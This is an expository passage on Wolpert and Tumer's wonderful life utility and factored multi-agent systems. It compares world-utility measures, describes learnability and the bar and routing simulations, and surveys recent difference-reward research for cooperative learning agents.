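Ensuring that every agent gets something can also greatly lower total utility. Suppose ten agents share ten goods and the first agent only wants good 1. Each later agent i values good i − 1 at almost 1 and good i at almost nothing. If every agent must get something it values, the first agent must get good 1. Agent 2 then has to get good 2, agent 3 good 3, and so on, although each hardly values the good it gets. The total is then about 1, compared with about 9 if the first agent gets nothing.

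### Total, minimum and product

The total, the minimum and the product of the payoffs all satisfy weak triviality if no payoff is negative, but they may be highest at different outcomes. Suppose A values four goods at 0.55, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.05, and B values them at 0.50, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30.

| World utility | Best allocation for A | Best allocation for B | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
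| Total | first three goods | fourth good | (0.95, 0.30) | 1.25 |
| Product | first two goods | last two goods | (0.75, 0.45) | 1.20 |
| Minimum | first good | last three goods | (0.55, 0.50) | 1.05 |

All three allocations are Pareto optimal, so choosing between them still requires a measure of world utility. The total does not depend on how payoffs are divided among the agents. The minimum depends only on the worst-off agent's payoff, and maximizing it here lowers A's payoff by 0.20 to raise B's by 0.05. The product is a compromise, since a given percentage increase in any agent's payoff raises it by the same amount.

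The product is also more practical because, unlike both other measures, it does not need a common scale for the agents' payoffs. Multiplying all of one agent's payoffs by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the ranking of outcomes does not change. But a single payoff of 0 makes the product 0, however well everyone else does.

### People outside the game

World utility may also depend on people who are not among the agents. In the earlier example of two firms, the price exceeds the unit cost by 12 minus the firms' combined output. The customers' gain is what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay, which here is half the square of the combined output.

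| Combined output | Firms' profits | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (the firms collude) | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| 8 (Nash equilibrium) | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| 12 (price equals cost) | 0 | 72 | 72 |

By colluding, each firm raises its profit from 16 to 18, but the total benefit to firms and customers falls from 64 to 54. If only the firms count as agents and world utility is this total, the system is not weakly trivial, because a change can benefit every agent and still lower world utility.

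Counting the customers as another agent restores weak triviality, but it doesn't single out any outcome in the table, because all three are then Pareto optimal. Guaranteeing each firm a profit of 18 could even do harm, because the firms would then have to produce the collusive output, the only output that earns them 36 together.

Wolpert and Tumer mention antitrust law as an attempt to deal with such cases by changing the agents' rewards. Their own method does the same for learning programs.

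### Factored systems and the wonderful life utility

Because agents act separately, Wolpert and Tumer replace weak triviality with a condition on changes by one agent at a time. A system is factored if, for every agent i, any two of its actions aᵢ and a′ᵢ, and any actions a₋ᵢ of the others,

gᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) > gᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) exactly when G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) > G(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

Their general definition also covers an action's later consequences. The helping game is not factored if world utility is the sum of the payoffs, because an agent that stops helping gains 1 while the sum falls by 2.

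The simplest way to make a system factored is to give every agent G itself as its payoff. Wolpert and Tumer prefer the *wonderful life utility*, which they named after Frank Capra's film about a man who sees what the world would be like if he had never been born:

WLUᵢ = G(what happened) − G(what happened, with agent i's contribution removed).

Agent i cannot influence the second term, so the resulting game is strategically equivalent to one in which every agent receives G. To calculate the second term, the designer removes agent i's contribution from the record and leaves everything else unchanged. The designer needs a formula for G but does not have to predict how the other agents would have behaved without agent i.

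In the helping game, an agent's wonderful life utility is 2 if it helps and 0 if it does not, so both agents help.

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its own payoff by changing its action alone. In a factored system, no such change can raise world utility G either, so every equilibrium is a local maximum of G. The outcome with the highest G is also an equilibrium, because any agent that gained by changing its action alone would also raise G, which is already at its maximum. Wolpert and Tumer reached the same conclusion for their extreme case, where every action has an exact guarantee, but the argument here also allows agents to affect each other.

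A local maximum can be far below the best outcome. Suppose 15 programs play the minimum-effort game and each receives the group's total earnings as its payoff. If all of them choose effort 1, a program that chooses 2 alone lowers the total by $0.10, so none of them switches, even though the total would be almost twice as high if everyone chose 7. Subtracting the wonderful life term from each payoff does not change this. Vetta's theorem does not apply, because the minimum-effort game lacks diminishing returns.

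Factored systems also offer individual agents no protection. Suppose one agent can take an action that lowers a second agent's utility by 1,000 and raises a third's by 1,001. The action raises the sum of utilities by 1, so an agent with a factored utility will take it. It would also do so if the loss were 1,000,000 and the gain 1,000,001. Wolpert and Tumer acknowledge that the harm to other agents' utilities can be arbitrarily large. The designer of a data network may not mind what happens to a single router's traffic, but people and firms could have good reason to leave such a system.

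### Why agents need a clear signal

Giving every agent G would work as well as the wonderful life utility if only incentives mattered, but a learning program also has to find out from its rewards which actions are good. In a large system, G depends on so many other agents that a single program can hardly detect the effect of its own action. Wolpert and Tumer define the *learnability* of a utility as the average size of its changes when the agent itself acts differently, divided by the average size of its changes when the others do. The wonderful life utility is usually much more learnable than G, because subtracting the second term removes much of what the other agents cause.

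Learnability is infinite when an agent's payoff depends only on its own action, as in the extreme case of the 1999 proposal. Such payoffs are ideal for a learner, but they usually cannot also be factored. Suppose one agent chooses a number x, another chooses y, and world utility is G = xy. If the first agent's payoff depends only on x, it will choose the same x whatever y is, even though a higher x raises G when y is positive and lowers it when y is negative. Exact guarantees can therefore make an agent pursue the wrong goal. When an agent's best action for G depends on what the others do, a factored utility must depend on what they do too.

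In the helping game, the two properties are compatible, because what an agent adds to the sum does not depend on the other agent.

### The bar experiments

Wolpert and Tumer compared three rewards in the simulated bar with 168 agents and seven nights. When visitors split each night's value equally, world reward fell as the agents learned. It reached its maximum both when every agent received G and when every agent received the wonderful life reward. On average over 50 runs, this took 6,500 weeks with G, more than 30 times as long as with the wonderful life reward. In a version where only one night had any value, it took 1,250 weeks with G, five times as long as with the wonderful life reward.

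Wolpert and Tumer calculate that the wonderful life reward is about 11 times as learnable as G when the agents spread evenly over the week. It also needs less communication, because an agent only has to know the attendance on its own night, while calculating G requires the attendance on all seven.

The second term is correct only if the designer removes everything the agent influences. Wolpert and Tumer tested what happens otherwise by adding followers, agents that always attend on the same night as their leader. Suppose G is 1 when a leader and its two followers attend on night 1, and 0 when they attend on night 0. Suppose also that the formula for G gives 2 when the leader attends on night 0 and the followers on night 1, although this never happens. If the designer removes only the leader's action by setting it to night 0, the leader earns 1 − 2 = −1 for choosing night 1 and 0 for choosing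 night 0, so it will choose the wrong night.

In simulations with such rewards, performance worsened over time when the designer had guessed at random which agents each leader influenced. At week 500, a program corrected the guesses by identifying agents whose attendance was correlated. World reward then rose quickly to its maximum.

The designer can also choose what replaces the agent's action. Wolpert and Tumer tested this in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* with 60 agents that attended on between one and six nights a week. Replacing an agent's action with an average one, which in the simplest version was a seventh of a visit to each night, worked well in all six cases. Giving every agent G as its reward performed poorly in all of them. A drawback of the average action is that calculating the reward once again requires the attendance for all seven nights.

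### The routing experiments

Tumer and Wolpert applied the same idea to data networks, including the network from the road example with six drivers. In the standard method, each router sends its packets along the path that currently has the lowest cost for them, and the simulation gave these routers the exact values of all current costs. The alternative routers learned to reduce a wonderful life cost, which also counts the delays they cause to other traffic. The table shows the average cost per packet in the drivers' network.

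| Traffic | Cheapest path, no connecting link | Cheapest path, with link | Wonderful life, no link | Wonderful life, with link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.50 | 31.00 | 55.56 | 31.00 |
| 2 | 61.00 | 52.00 | 61.10 | 51.69 |
| 3 | 66.50 | 73.00 | 66.65 | 64.45 |
| 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |

When traffic is light, the extra link helps both kinds of router. At a traffic level of 4, it raises the cost by 21% for routers that choose the lowest-cost path, but by less than 2% for wonderful life routers. In another network, the lowest-cost-path routers had costs up to 32% higher than those of the wonderful life routers.

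Tumer and Wolpert stress that their routers achieved this with less information, but the learning method was very simple, so they let a version with full knowledge of the network's loads make about half of the decisions. Without this help, the learning routers did about as well as the standard method in the drivers' network and worse in the largest network tested.

### Reward design in 2025 and 2026

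The wonderful life utility is still used, under the name *difference rewards*, but it is now one of several ways to tell agents how much they contributed. According to *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), most methods for cooperating agents keep a shared team reward and work out each agent's contribution inside the learning algorithm. One method compares the agent's action with a counterfactual baseline, and others divide an estimate of the team's future reward among the agents. Difference rewards change the reward itself, not the learning algorithm.

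*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines the two rewards that Wolpert and Tumer had compared. It trains systems of several agents that use software tools, and each agent's reward is a weighted sum of the team's success, the agent's own contribution to it and the quality of its tool use. The agent's own contribution is included because a reward that is the same for everyone does not show who contributed what, which was also the reason given in 1999. Rewarding tool use may weaken the link to world utility, because an agent could improve its tool use without improving the team's result.

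Rewards for individual contributions also work poorly when a result requires several agents to act together, as in the minimum-effort game. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by writing the team reward as a sum over all nonempty subsets of agents, where each subset obtains its reward only if its members cooperate. It assigns credit at several levels, from single agents to larger groups. With n agents there are 2ⁿ − 1 such subsets, more than a billion for 30 agents, so the designer of a large system cannot examine each one.
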